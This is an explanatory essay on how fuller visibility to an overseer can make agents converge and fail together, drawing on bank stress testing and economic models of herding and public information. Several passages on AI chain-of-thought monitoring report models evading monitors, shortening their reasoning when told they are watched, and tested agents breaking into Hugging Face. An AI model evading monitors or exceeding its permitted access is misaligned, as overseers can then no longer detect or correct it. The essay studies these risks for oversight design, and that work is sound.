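# When fuller transparency to an overseer makes the overseen system more fragile

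## How can a system grow more fragile while each part of it grows safer?

An overseer watches a set of agents and can reward, correct or stop them. For example, a bank supervisor examines loan books, an employer reads reports, and the developer of an AI system reads what the system writes. An overseer that sees more of what its agents hold, think or do can usually correct each of them better.

Greater visibility can also make agents more alike, because those who answer to the same overseer have the same reasons to change and often the same few ways of changing. If they end up with similar assets or methods, one event can make many of them fail at once. The overseer may then see fewer failures than before even though the system is more likely to collapse. Fragility here means the likelihood and severity of many agents failing together, as distinct from the failure rate of one agent. Bank regulators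 make this distinction between microprudential supervision, which concerns the soundness of individual firms, and macroprudential supervision, which concerns the soundness of the whole system.

*United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2023) argues that if banks respond to a new regulation by changing their business in similar ways, they become more likely to fail in the same circumstances. The cost to the economy can be large even if the regulation makes each bank less likely to default.

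### Who watches whom

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the country's largest banks. One of its main tools is the stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. The banks report data on their finances and risks, and the Fed runs the data through its own models under a scenario it also writes (Federal Reserve, 2026, background to the test). In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and share prices fell by 58%. The 32 tested banks would lose nearly $708 billion under that scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026, summary of results). Their common equity (roughly, shareholders' money) would fall from 12.8% of risk-weighted assets to 11.2%, against a required minimum of 4.5%.

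Since 2020, a large bank's stress test result has normally helped to set its stress capital buffer, the equity it must hold above the minimum. The Federal Reserve staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress testing framework* (2025) gives the formula as the fall from the starting capital ratio to the lowest projected one, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the projection and plans dividends worth 0.5% would need a buffer of 3.5%. A bank therefore needs less capital if it holds assets that lose little in the Fed's models, even if those assets would lose more in a real crisis.

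In AI monitoring, the overseer is usually the company that develops a model, and the agents are copies of that model doing tasks such as writing software. Current reasoning models write out step-by-step text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor is a person or another model that reads an AI system's outputs, reasoning or internal activity to detect misbehaviour. When the monitor flags a problem, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or investigate.

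Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a model's chain of thought is worth reading. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. Longer reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought, which works as a scratchpad. Because models first learn from human writing, they tend to fill it with language people can follow. But they do not have to write down all their reasoning, so a chain of thought can look harmless while the reasoning that matters happens elsewhere in the network.

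OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour. It depends on both the monitor and the agent, since a better monitor extracts more from the same chain of thought and some agents write chains of thought that are harder to interpret. Across 24 test environments, OpenAI found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

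### Three kinds of transparency

The word "transparency" covers three different things in these debates, and people often defend one with arguments that belong to another.

Visibility to the overseer is how much of the agents' positions, reasoning or internal state the overseer can observe. It grows when banks report more detailed loan data, or when an AI developer reads chains of thought as well as answers. Disclosure of the criteria is how much the agents know about the model, scenario or monitor used to judge them. Publication makes the overseer's information available to everyone, including the agents' rivals and creditors.

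For years the Federal Reserve collected detailed data from banks and published test results for each bank, but kept the full workings of its models to itself. Before the first test in 2009, many analysts warned that publishing loss estimates for named banks would be destabilising, but according to a Federal Reserve notice (2019), publication instead built confidence. That is evidence for publishing results, but not for telling banks exactly how the test will score each loan. In the same notice, the Fed warned that banks with the complete models could change their business to improve their results without reducing their risks. This is an example of gaming, which means scoring better on the overseer's measure without a matching gain in what the measure is for.

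Some commenters on the Fed's plans wanted it to tell the banks more without telling the public. The Fed declined because its practice is to publish any information about the test that it gives to banks. In American stress testing, disclosing the criteria to banks therefore also means publishing them, but this is a policy, and another supervisor could disclose them only to banks.

In the latest reform, the Fed's board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The banks and the public will learn more about the Fed, but the Fed won't necessarily learn more about the banks. The 2025 staff memo proposed collecting some additional data, but also dropping requirements for supporting documents, which would spare the average affected firm over 10,000 pages.

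AI developers face the same three choices. Korbak and colleagues want developers to monitor chains of thought but make no recommendation on showing them to users. Users might notice and report problems, but a company whose customers can read the reasoning may come under pressure to train it to look safe. The reasoning could then become less informative to the company itself. OpenAI's reasoning models give users only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, while Google displays the full text in one of its consoles but not through its API.

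Disclosing the criteria can even reduce how much an overseer sees. Gizmodo quotes the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on a test in which OpenAI told the model that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. That information alone could lead Astra to shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

### From watching to failing together

The argument that visibility can make a system more fragile has several steps. The overseer sees more and acts on what it sees. The agents adapt, and their holdings, methods or behaviour become more alike. They come to share an untested risk that the overseer's model or monitor does not measure, and when that risk materialises, they fail together.

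Gandhi and Purnanandam built a small theoretical model of the middle of this chain. Each bank divides its money between two risky assets. The return on each asset depends partly on a macroeconomic factor, which the regulator's risk model includes, and partly on a separate shock that only the bank knows about. Banks differ in how well they select and monitor borrowers, so they would hold different portfolios even without regulation. A bank managing its own risk also considers every source of loss, and may invest in an asset it handles less well if that makes its total return steadier.

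A stress test changes that calculation. Exposure to the macroeconomic factor can now make a bank fail the test, while exposure to the hidden shock cannot, so the hidden shock becomes the more attractive risk to take. Each bank then weighs its skill in an asset mainly against that asset's exposure to the tested factor. In the model, banks become more alike only when the tested factor is volatile enough relative to the overall volatility of the assets and the capital requirement actually constrains them. The effect of actual stress tests is therefore an empirical question, and in the paper's data the share prices of tested American banks did come to move more closely together.

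An overseer may see less than it supposes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for useful monitoring of AI reasoning, and any of them can fail. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must match the computation behind the answer, the monitor must catch the harm in it, and the chain of thought must reveal something that the AI's actions alone do not.

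An overseer may also not act on what it sees, or not run the monitoring it has. The Fed decided in February 2026 to leave banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, so the 2026 stress test did not reset them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitoring, which was not running, would probably have caught the activity.

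Agents may have no reason to adapt, or may adapt in different directions. In AI, much of the adaptation happens in training, which the developer controls. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the developer rewards only correct final answers, training puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look benign, though indirect pressure remains possible. Convergence may also be harmless. If ten householders all replace thatch with slate, their houses become more alike, but a fire is no more likely to destroy the whole street. And agents that share a risk may be strong enough to survive it. The common equity ratios of stress-tested American banks have more than doubled since 2009, so it now takes a larger shock to exhaust their capital.

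The claim depends on all five transitions holding. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Even good evidence for one step therefore leaves the conclusion well short of established.

The chain also starts differently in AI. Banks begin with different portfolios and may grow alike, but copies of one model are alike from release. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), treats the underlying model as a common exposure of every agent that runs on it. Convergence in the strict sense therefore concerns different models, which might grow alike if their developers train or select them against similar monitors. Within one family of models, the worry is that after a developer removes the faults its monitor catches, any fault the monitor misses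 remains in every copy.

AI models "may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor", according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), published when Astra appeared. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions, but that models of its class could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. It shows that a lower rate of observed misbehaviour can coincide with weaker detection, but not that monitoring caused the weakness or that many copies would fail at once.

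### Ten agents and one shock

An example with invented numbers shows how a system can grow more fragile while each part of it grows safer. The system has ten agents. Each year, each agent fails on its own with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a shared shock makes all ten fail with probability *c*. Each agent's total probability of failing in a given year is therefore *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

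Suppose an overseer gains a clearer view of the agents and corrects many of their individual faults, so that *q* falls from 5% to 1%. In the process, the agents become more alike, and *c* rises from 0.1% to 1%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Separate failure of one agent (*q*) | 5% | 1% |
| Shared shock (*c*) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Total failure rate of one agent (*p*) | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Expected failures per year among the ten | 0.51 | 0.20 |
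| Chance of a year without any failure | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that five or more fail together | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| Correlation between two agents' failures | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Each agent has become less than half as likely to fail, but a collapse of at least half the group has become about nine times as likely. With *q* at 1%, the probability of the shared shock could rise to about 4.1%, some forty times its original value, before any single agent was as likely to fail as it had been at the start.

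The rise in *c* is an assumption. An overseer that can see every agent's position may be the only party able to notice that they all hold the same thing, and it could use that knowledge to lower *c*.

Even with these numbers, the change may be for the better. Suppose one failure does one unit of harm, and a joint collapse, meaning five or more failures together, does *K* units on top of the harm from the failures themselves. The expected yearly harm is then 0.5095 + 0.00106*K* before the change and 0.1990 + 0.0100*K* after it. The second figure is larger only if *K* exceeds about 35, which means that losing all ten would have to do about 45 units of harm, compared with 10 for ten separate failures. Below that threshold, society is better off with the more fragile system. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If *c* had risen only to 0.2%, *K* would have to exceed 400.

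Whether real collapses are that damaging depends on the setting. When one bank fails, others can buy its assets and take over its customers. When many fail at once, they all have to sell to few buyers, and this fire sale lowers prices further and weakens the surviving banks. Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, derives a version of this effect for financial markets in which the welfare loss grows with the square of the number of correlated trading strategies. If losses from failures among the ten agents followed such a rule, a total collapse would cause a loss of 100 units, and the expected yearly loss would rise from 0.82 to 1.11. But if the agents are AI systems that draft routine documents, ten bad drafts may do only about ten times as much harm as one, and the change is clearly an improvement.

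The last row of the table gives the correlation between two agents' failures. If both agents have failure rate *p*, the correlation is the probability that both fail, minus *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). It is zero if the failures are independent, positive if the agents fail together more often than independent failures would, and one if neither agent ever fails without the other. Before the change, if one agent had failed, the chance that a given other agent had failed in the same year was about 7%. After the change, with a correlation of 0.50, that chance is about 51%.

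Averages don't show this fragility, because the expected number of failures is the sum of the individual probabilities, however the failures are related. Ten agents that each have a 2% chance of failing in a year produce 0.2 failures a year on average, whether they fail separately or all in the same year. An overseer who knew only the 2% rate and assumed independence would put the chance of five or more failures in a year at less than one in a million, when in the example it is one in a hundred.

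The overseer will be slow to discover the error from experience. If the shared shock has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen in a given decade. In a decade without it, the overseer can expect to see one failure instead of the five it would have seen under the old regime. That record looks like a success, and for the individual agents it is one. To detect the danger before the shock happens, the overseer has to check directly whether the agents have similar holdings or make similar mistakes.

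Adding more agents does not help either. Separate failures average out in a large group, but the shared shock does not. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for AI agents that run on a common model, where the part of the risk that comes from the model cannot fall below a fixed minimum, however many agents there are. Their numbers, too, are illustrative. With a hundred agents instead of ten, the chance that half or more fail together is still 1%.

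## Why do people and institutions act more alike when they are watched?

The rise in shared risk in the ten-agent example was an assumption. Whether real agents become more alike under an overseer depends on what they gain from doing so. Much of the economic research on this question starts with someone who wants to be thought good at their job.

Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that an employer who pays an agent to work hard never loses by learning more about what the agent does. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, examines when that stops being true. In Prat's model, the agent has to exercise judgement and wants a reputation for ability, but the employer cannot write a contract that pays for good judgement. Seeing the result of a decision, such as a fund's return, helps the employer. But if the employer can see the decision itself, such as the list of shares the fund holds,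 the agent may ignore useful knowledge and do what an able agent would be expected to do.

### Looking able

Suppose ten loan officers must each judge whether a property market is sound or overheated. It is sound 70% of the time. Half of the officers are able and read the market correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and read it correctly 55% of the time. No officer knows which kind they are, so each can expect to read the market correctly 72.5% of the time. When an officer reads the market as overheated, there is a 53% chance that it is, so the officer is slightly more likely to be right by following that reading than by answering "sound".

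In another case, the bank sees each officer's answer but never learns how the market turned out. If the officers report what they read, the able ones answer "sound" 66% of the time and the weak ones 52%, because the market usually is sound and able officers recognise this more often. The bank would therefore estimate a 56% chance that an officer who says "sound" is able, compared with 41% for one who says "overheated". All ten officers do better by saying "sound", even if they read "overheated".

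| | Officers report what they read | All answer "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given officer is wrong | 27.5% | 30% |
| Chance that six or more of the ten are wrong | 3% | 30% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | about 1 in 400,000 | 30% |

The middle column assumes that the officers make their mistakes independently. Each officer is wrong only slightly more often than before, but the chance that most of them are wrong together has risen about tenfold. The bank can also no longer tell able officers from weak ones, because they all give the same answer.

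This outcome depends on the bank not learning the results. If agents are equally good at recognising both states, Prat's condition for honest reporting is that their average accuracy exceeds the prior probability of the likelier state. Here the accuracy is 72.5% and the prior is 70%, so the officers report what they read if the bank always finds out what happened to the market. An officer who reads "overheated" can then expect the bank to put their chance of being able at 41% on average if they say so, and 39% if they say "sound". Because this difference is small, the officers would go back to saying "sound" if the bank learned the result less than about 84% of the time.

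Agents may still conform when their employer fully learns the results, if ability shows in only one of the states. In Prat's example, the two states are equally likely and weak agents guess at random. Able agents always recognise state 1, but in state 0 they guess too. An agent who chooses 1 is thought able with probability 2/3 if right and 1/2 if wrong. An agent who chooses 0 is thought able with probability 1/2 if right and zero if wrong, since no able agent would have missed state 1. Choosing 1 is therefore never worse for an agent's reputation, so agents choose it regardless of what they know and are right half the time. If the employer saw only results, agents would use what they know and be right five times in eight. A tax inspector whose skill lies in spotting fraud may face the same incentive, because raising a suspicion looks clever even when it is unfounded.

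Prat's model has a single agent, but it can be extended to explain why many agents act alike if they answer to the same overseer and so face the same idea of what an able person would do. This explanation is most plausible where results are slow or rare. Prat mentions health reforms, whose provisions are visible at once but whose effects take years. A bank's preparations for a crisis are an even clearer case, since only a crisis tests them.

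Seeing more results is not a sure remedy either. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that it can hurt the overseer when some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flood. An expert who wants to be proved right will predict no flood, but the homeowner may still want sandbags. If the expert's advice decides the matter, checking more closely whether the prediction came true makes the house less safe. This is a serious qualification because fragility is about rare and damaging events.

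Prat's evidence from practice is suggestive at most. A 1992 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny found that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did. Pension sponsors question managers about their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns, so the finding fits the model. But pension funds differ from mutual funds in other ways, and lower returns do not show that the managers held similar shares. Prat also notes that the thirty or more countries with open-government codes all allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. Their governments evidently share the worry, but that does not show it is correct.

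Even an overseer persuaded by this argument would find it hard not to look. Once an agent has made an honest decision, examining it helps the overseer judge the agent's ability. In Prat's model, the temptation to look is greatest in the cases where the overseer should have promised beforehand not to. An agent who expects the overseer to break that promise will conform anyway.

### Copying a colleague

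The loan officers conform without seeing one another's answers. People who can see what their colleagues do have a further reason to agree with them. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their standing in the job market may rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own, even though this is wasteful for society.

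In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers get informative signals and tend to make the same mistakes as one another, while other managers get only noise. Employers see both decisions and, later, the profit. Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that any two smart managers always receive the same signal, and that the other managers' signals are random, like coin tosses. Two managers whose signals disagree cannot both be smart. If the second manager openly contradicts the first, the chance that the second is smart falls from one half to one third. Copying reveals nothing and leaves the chance at one half, so the second manager copies. If the investment then fails, both managers were wrong, but employers know that smart managers are often wrong together. Economists call this sharing the blame.

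Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that managers can herd even if smart managers do not tend to make the same mistakes. Once earlier decisions have made one state look likely enough, a manager wants to appear to have received the likelier signal, much as the loan officers did. But managers who know a good deal about their own ability have a reason to stand out, and some weak ones contradict their predecessor just to look confident. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding". Watching experts who know how good they are could therefore make them act less alike.

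An overseer also makes copying possible when it publishes managers' portfolios rather than collecting them in confidence. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) presents a model in which fund managers with good reputations pay for research and those with poor reputations herd. Requiring managers to disclose their portfolios more often may protect investors, but it also makes it easier to follow a better manager's choices without doing the research.

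People sometimes act alike because they learn from one another's choices, rather than to protect their reputations. If several people have looked into an investment and bought it, a newcomer who cares only about profit may reasonably conclude that they had good reasons. After enough purchases, newcomers buy regardless of what they find in their own research, so nobody learns anything further from their decisions. This kind of herding can happen without an overseer, so evidence that people copy one another doesn't show that being watched made them do it.

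### When the overseer publishes what it knows

Publication can also make people act more alike by giving them all the same information. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analyses a large group of agents who each choose a number. Each wants their number to be close to both the true state of the economy, θ, and the numbers the others choose. Traders are the natural example, since the price at which they can sell depends on other traders' opinions. A parameter *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight each agent puts on matching the others.

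Everyone sees a public signal *y*, and each agent *i* also has a private signal *x*ᵢ. Both equal the truth plus random noise. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise: α for the public signal and β for the private ones. An agent who cared only about the truth would weight the two signals by their precisions, choosing (α*y* + β*x*ᵢ)/(α + β). In the equilibrium that Morris and Shin derive, agent *i* chooses

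*a*ᵢ = [α*y* + (1 − *r*)β*x*ᵢ] / [α + (1 − *r*)β].

The private signal counts for less, by the factor 1 − *r*. Both signals help an agent estimate the truth, but the public one is also a better guide to what others will do, because they have all seen it. They also know that everyone else has seen it, so an agent who tries to guess what others think that others think relies on it even more. With equally precise signals and *r* = 0.75, rational agents give the public signal 80% of the weight, although half would be best for estimating the truth.

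Does this make the group worse off? In the model, matching the others is a zero-sum race, so only the distance from the truth matters to society. The expected squared error of each agent is

[α + (1 − *r*)²β] / [α + (1 − *r*)β]².

More precise private information always brings agents' actions closer to the truth on average. A more precise public signal moves them further away when α/β, the ratio of public to private precision, is less than (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), where *r* is the weight agents put on matching each other rather than the truth. This can happen only if *r* is above one half and private information is much more precise than the public signal. Improving the public signal then does harm because agents rely on it more than its quality warrants.

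Statistical offices have faced versions of this problem. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures was unsettling financial markets. Some observers also blamed faulty British earnings data for needlessly tight credit in 1998.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, objected that the condition almost never holds. The expression (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) has a maximum of one eighth, at *r* = 0.75. So a better public signal can do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the public signal, and for other values of *r* the required ratio is even higher. Central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any single trader does, and Romer and Romer found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. Svensson also compared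 publishing with not publishing at all, and found that agents are always better off with the public signal if it is at least as precise as each private one.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply under the same title, accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the precision required for publishing can still be high. Publishing is better than silence only if α exceeds (2*r* − 1)β. If *r* is 0.95, the public signal has to be more than 90% as precise as a private one.

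They also dropped the assumption that all errors are independent. In their example, two agents share a mistaken piece of conventional wisdom, and one of the central bank's two sources contains the same mistake. Suppose *r* is one half and the mistake affects that source at full strength. An estimate that combines both sources is then twice as precise as the clean source alone. But the agents' expected squared error is 0.39 if the bank publishes the combined estimate and 0.35 if it publishes the clean source alone, because the combined estimate errs in the same direction as the agents' own information. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume half strength. Publishing the combined estimate then cuts the error to 0.20.

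A central bank also watches markets to learn about the economy. Morris and colleagues warn that the more successfully the bank shapes traders' beliefs, the more markets will reflect its own views. An overseer in this position may take agreement with its published opinion as evidence that the opinion is correct.

Later work has not settled the dispute over welfare. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank intervene in the economy as well as disclose information, and found that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case against disclosure. Models by Angeletos and Pavan and by Hellwig, in which society also loses when agents act differently from one another, favor publication more. Murayama (2025) finds that an agent on the periphery of a network may withhold information to keep the well-connected core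 from overreacting to it, even when publishing it would be better for everyone.

Svensson's objection is strong for the typical agent's error, but fragility depends on whether agents' errors coincide. By the same equations, under Svensson's benchmark of equal precision, with both precisions set to 1 and *r* to 0.75, publication cuts each agent's expected squared error from 1 to 0.68 but raises the correlation between two agents' errors from zero to 0.94. With ten agents, the expected squared error of their average choice rises from 0.10 to 0.64, because averaging largely cancels private mistakes but not the shared one. Morris and Shin note that an overseer who cares about the average would want agents to rely mainly on their private information. For ten agents with equally precise signals, the ideal weight on the public signal is one eleventh.

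This calculation overstates the benefit of secrecy because it treats private mistakes as fully independent. Traders who read the same newspapers already share errors before officials publish anything, so publication reduces diversity by less. The extra weight agents give the public signal also depends on their wanting to match each other. Where agents gain by being different, as firms do when they avoid flooding the same market, Morris and Shin find that they rely too heavily on private information instead.

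### What changed when the Fed published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members: seven governors based in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional reserve banks. All of them join the discussion, and twelve vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the archives still held typed transcripts, which members had not known about. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

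Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the unexpected change as a natural experiment to test whether members became more reluctant to disagree. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, summarise the study as finding that members voiced less disagreement with the chair after the change. But the economy was also changing, so a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that members disagreed less because their decisions had become easier.

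Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy at the same meetings, but newcomers had more reputation still to build, so publication should have affected them more. Earlier research had found that inexperienced share analysts stray less from the consensus forecast than experienced ones. The researchers used transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan between 1987 and 2006, about 5.5 million words in total. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, so the researchers could measure how much of each statement was about each topic.

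The effects differed between the two main parts of the meeting. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers began to use more numbers and cover more topics. In the discussion of policy, where the chair speaks first and others have to react, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues read the first change as a sign of better preparation and the second as conformity.

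To weigh the gain from preparation against the loss from conformity, the researchers measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues later discussed. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain was at least as important as the loss. They inferred this from who picked up whose topics and did not measure whether interest rate decisions improved.

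The narrower and more agreeable policy discussion is the best evidence here that people converge when they know others will read their words. But it only shows what they said in the meeting, and disagreement may have moved elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. Private talks with the chair can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked only at the regional presidents, who had fewer chances for such conversations.

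According to the figures Calomiris cites, Fed governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Their rate fell from about 5.5 dissents a year to one every five years. Reserve Bank presidents cast 241, 72 of them after 1993, so their rate fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. The Fed publishes the transcripts of both groups, so publication alone cannot explain why only the governors almost stopped dissenting. Another possible explanation is the chair's power. Final decisions have historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025).

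Members may also agree because they have persuaded each other. *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, 2025) analysed the wording of the transcripts and found that members learn from one another during a meeting. When a committee shares information well, its members' views end up closer together, which is one reason for having a committee. To distinguish this from members hiding the same doubt, we would need to know whether their forecasting errors became more correlated after 1993, but these studies measured only speech and votes.

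### Behind the curtain

Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) reports an experiment that took observation away. It was run in a very large mobile phone factory in southern China, laid out so that managers could see every production line. Student researchers who took jobs on the lines found that workers knew faster ways of doing their tasks but went back to the official method when a manager came near, because hiding an improvement was less trouble than explaining it.

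Bernstein then had curtains put up around four of the factory's 32 lines, chosen at random. Workers inside could still see one another, and managers could still count the phones each line produced. Output of defect-free phones on the curtained lines rose by roughly 10 to 15%. Workers could try changes, pass them on to their neighbours and fix small problems without anyone outside watching.

In Prat's terms, the managers could no longer see actions but could still see results, and performance improved. But the workers had not been trying to look clever, and the watched lines were less alike than they appeared, since the official method was partly a show for visitors. Under observation, the factory had lost honest information and some of the benefit of experiment. The curtains also kept out interruptions and may have drawn the teams closer, so privacy from managers may not explain the whole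 gain. Bernstein measured output, so his results don't show whether methods on the curtained lines grew more varied, or whether lines in full view were more likely to break down together.

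## How can an overseer's own rules and rescues push everyone together?

The loan officers and committee members conformed because of what others might think of them. An overseer can also make agents more alike when nobody's reputation is at stake, by giving them all the same limit, comparing them with one another, rewarding them for spreading their risks, or rescuing them only when they fail together. Some of these mechanisms require the overseer to see a great deal, while others work even if it sees almost nothing.

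### A limit that binds everyone at once

Many banks and funds limit how much they could lose in a bad period. They often measure this with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as 1% of the time. Firms estimate it largely from past price movements, so when prices start to swing more widely, an unchanged holding counts as riskier. European banks with approved models also use value at risk to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses, so the measure is part of the overseer's rules as well as a private precaution.

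Suppose ten funds each hold 100 units of the same asset, and each must keep its holding multiplied by the asset's daily volatility at or below 3. At a volatility of 3%, a fund may hold at most 100 units. Bad news then raises volatility to 4%, which lowers the maximum to 75. Each fund sells 25 units, so together they sell 250.

Sales on that scale push the price down, which raises the volatility the funds measure. If every 100 sold adds 0.2 percentage points, measured volatility rises to 4.5%. The limit now allows each fund about 67, so together they have to sell another 83. Each further round of sales is smaller, and the process settles with volatility at 4.7% and a total of 366 sold, almost 50% more than the original news required. In a thin market, where every 100 sold adds 0.5 points, the funds sell more than half of what they own.

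| | All ten funds use the limit | Only three do |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the first round | 250 | 75 |
| Sold in total, normal market | 366 | 84 |
| Final volatility, normal market | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Sold in total, thin market | 558 | 100 |
| Final volatility, thin market | 6.8% | 4.5% |

No fund has broken its limit or misjudged the asset. When only three funds use the measure, the other seven can wait, and any that buy will soften the fall further. When all ten use it, they must all sell at once and none can buy.

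Morris and Shin argued in *Risk Management with Interdependent Choice* (1999) that standard risk models treat price movements as something traders cannot influence, but in a crisis prices depend on what other traders do. Persaud argued in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000) that both market-sensitive risk management and transparency can destabilise markets in which investors herd. Institutional Investor's *mass in motion* describes how selling might start when a small rise in an asset's volatility sets off internal alarms at a handful of institutions with large holdings, and notes that many banks follow the same guidelines.

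Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market with and without a value-at-risk limit. With the limit, prices and liquidity were lower and volatility was higher, especially in crises. Daníelsson (2003), in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, applied this reasoning to Basel II, the international rules then under negotiation, which tied a bank's capital directly to its measured risk. He warned that the rules might increase risk for individual banks and for the whole system.

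But without such limits, traders may take too much risk when others bear part of the cost. *What happens when you regulate risk?* (Daníelsson and Zigrand, 2003) includes this problem in its model and finds that risk-sensitive regulation can lower systemic risk, and makes it worse only in some situations. But the regulation also raises volatility, reduces liquidity and makes asset prices move more closely together.

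These are models and simulations, but something like the loop has happened in practice. In the week of 6 August 2007, many computer-driven share-trading funds lost heavily. Khandani and Lo inferred that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry, which hurt others with similar holdings and made them sell too. No regulator had chosen those funds' methods, so firms can create the problem by themselves.

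The loop requires a common rule, or at least a common method, but it can occur even if the ten funds can't see one another's holdings and the overseer can't see any of them. An overseer that saw all the holdings could work out in advance that a rise in volatility to 4% would force sales of 250.

### Moving toward the middle

An overseer can compare firms with their peers, in contrast, only if it can see many of them. European banks may, with permission, use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank that expects fewer of its borrowers to default needs less capital, so supervisors worry about default estimates that are too low. Article 78 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive therefore requires supervisors to compare the banks' models. As adopted in 2013, it requires banks to run their models on common benchmark portfolios at least once a year, and supervisors must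 investigate any bank whose results differ significantly from those of most of its peers.

The drafters foresaw that this could make banks too similar. Supervisors must pay attention to particularly low as well as particularly high diversity. Their corrective actions must not "lead to standardisation or preferred methods", create wrong incentives or "cause herd behaviour".

This safeguard covers only decisions about corrective action, which a supervisor takes when a bank's model clearly understates the capital it needs and differences in risk do not explain the gap. It does not cover the comparison, the questions a supervisor asks an unusual bank, or the bank's wish to avoid those questions.

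For example, suppose that 2% of a certain type of borrower default each year. Nine banks share a flaw in their data and estimate 1%, while a tenth correctly estimates 2%. Article 78 gives a supervisor no ground for ordering the tenth bank to lower its estimate, because that estimate is not too low. But the tenth bank stands out in the comparison, and its rivals need less capital for the same loans. If it moves to 1%, the comparison will show no disagreement, even though all ten estimates are half the true rate.

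The European Banking Authority (EBA), which runs the comparison across the EU, recognised in its *Technical advice on benchmarking pursuant to Article 78(9) CRD* (2015) that agreement among peers is not enough. It recommended using the results alongside other evidence, above all tests of banks' past forecasts against what happened. It also pointed out that a national supervisor with only a few banks often cannot judge whether diversity is high or low. The EBA can, because it has data from the whole EU. Wide visibility therefore lets an overseer push outliers toward the middle, but the overseer also needs it to notice that everyone has become too similar.

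Outsiders can hardly check whether supervisors respect the ban on causing herd behaviour. In 2015, most national supervisors believed they did not have to tell the EBA about their corrective actions, and the EBA asked for the law to require at least a summary. The 2024 amendments, in the text published by the Council of the EU, did not add that duty to Article 78. They kept the ban but replaced "diversity" with "variability" in the list of things supervisors must watch. The EBA does now ask supervisors in a questionnaire what they plan to do about each bank's market-risk model.

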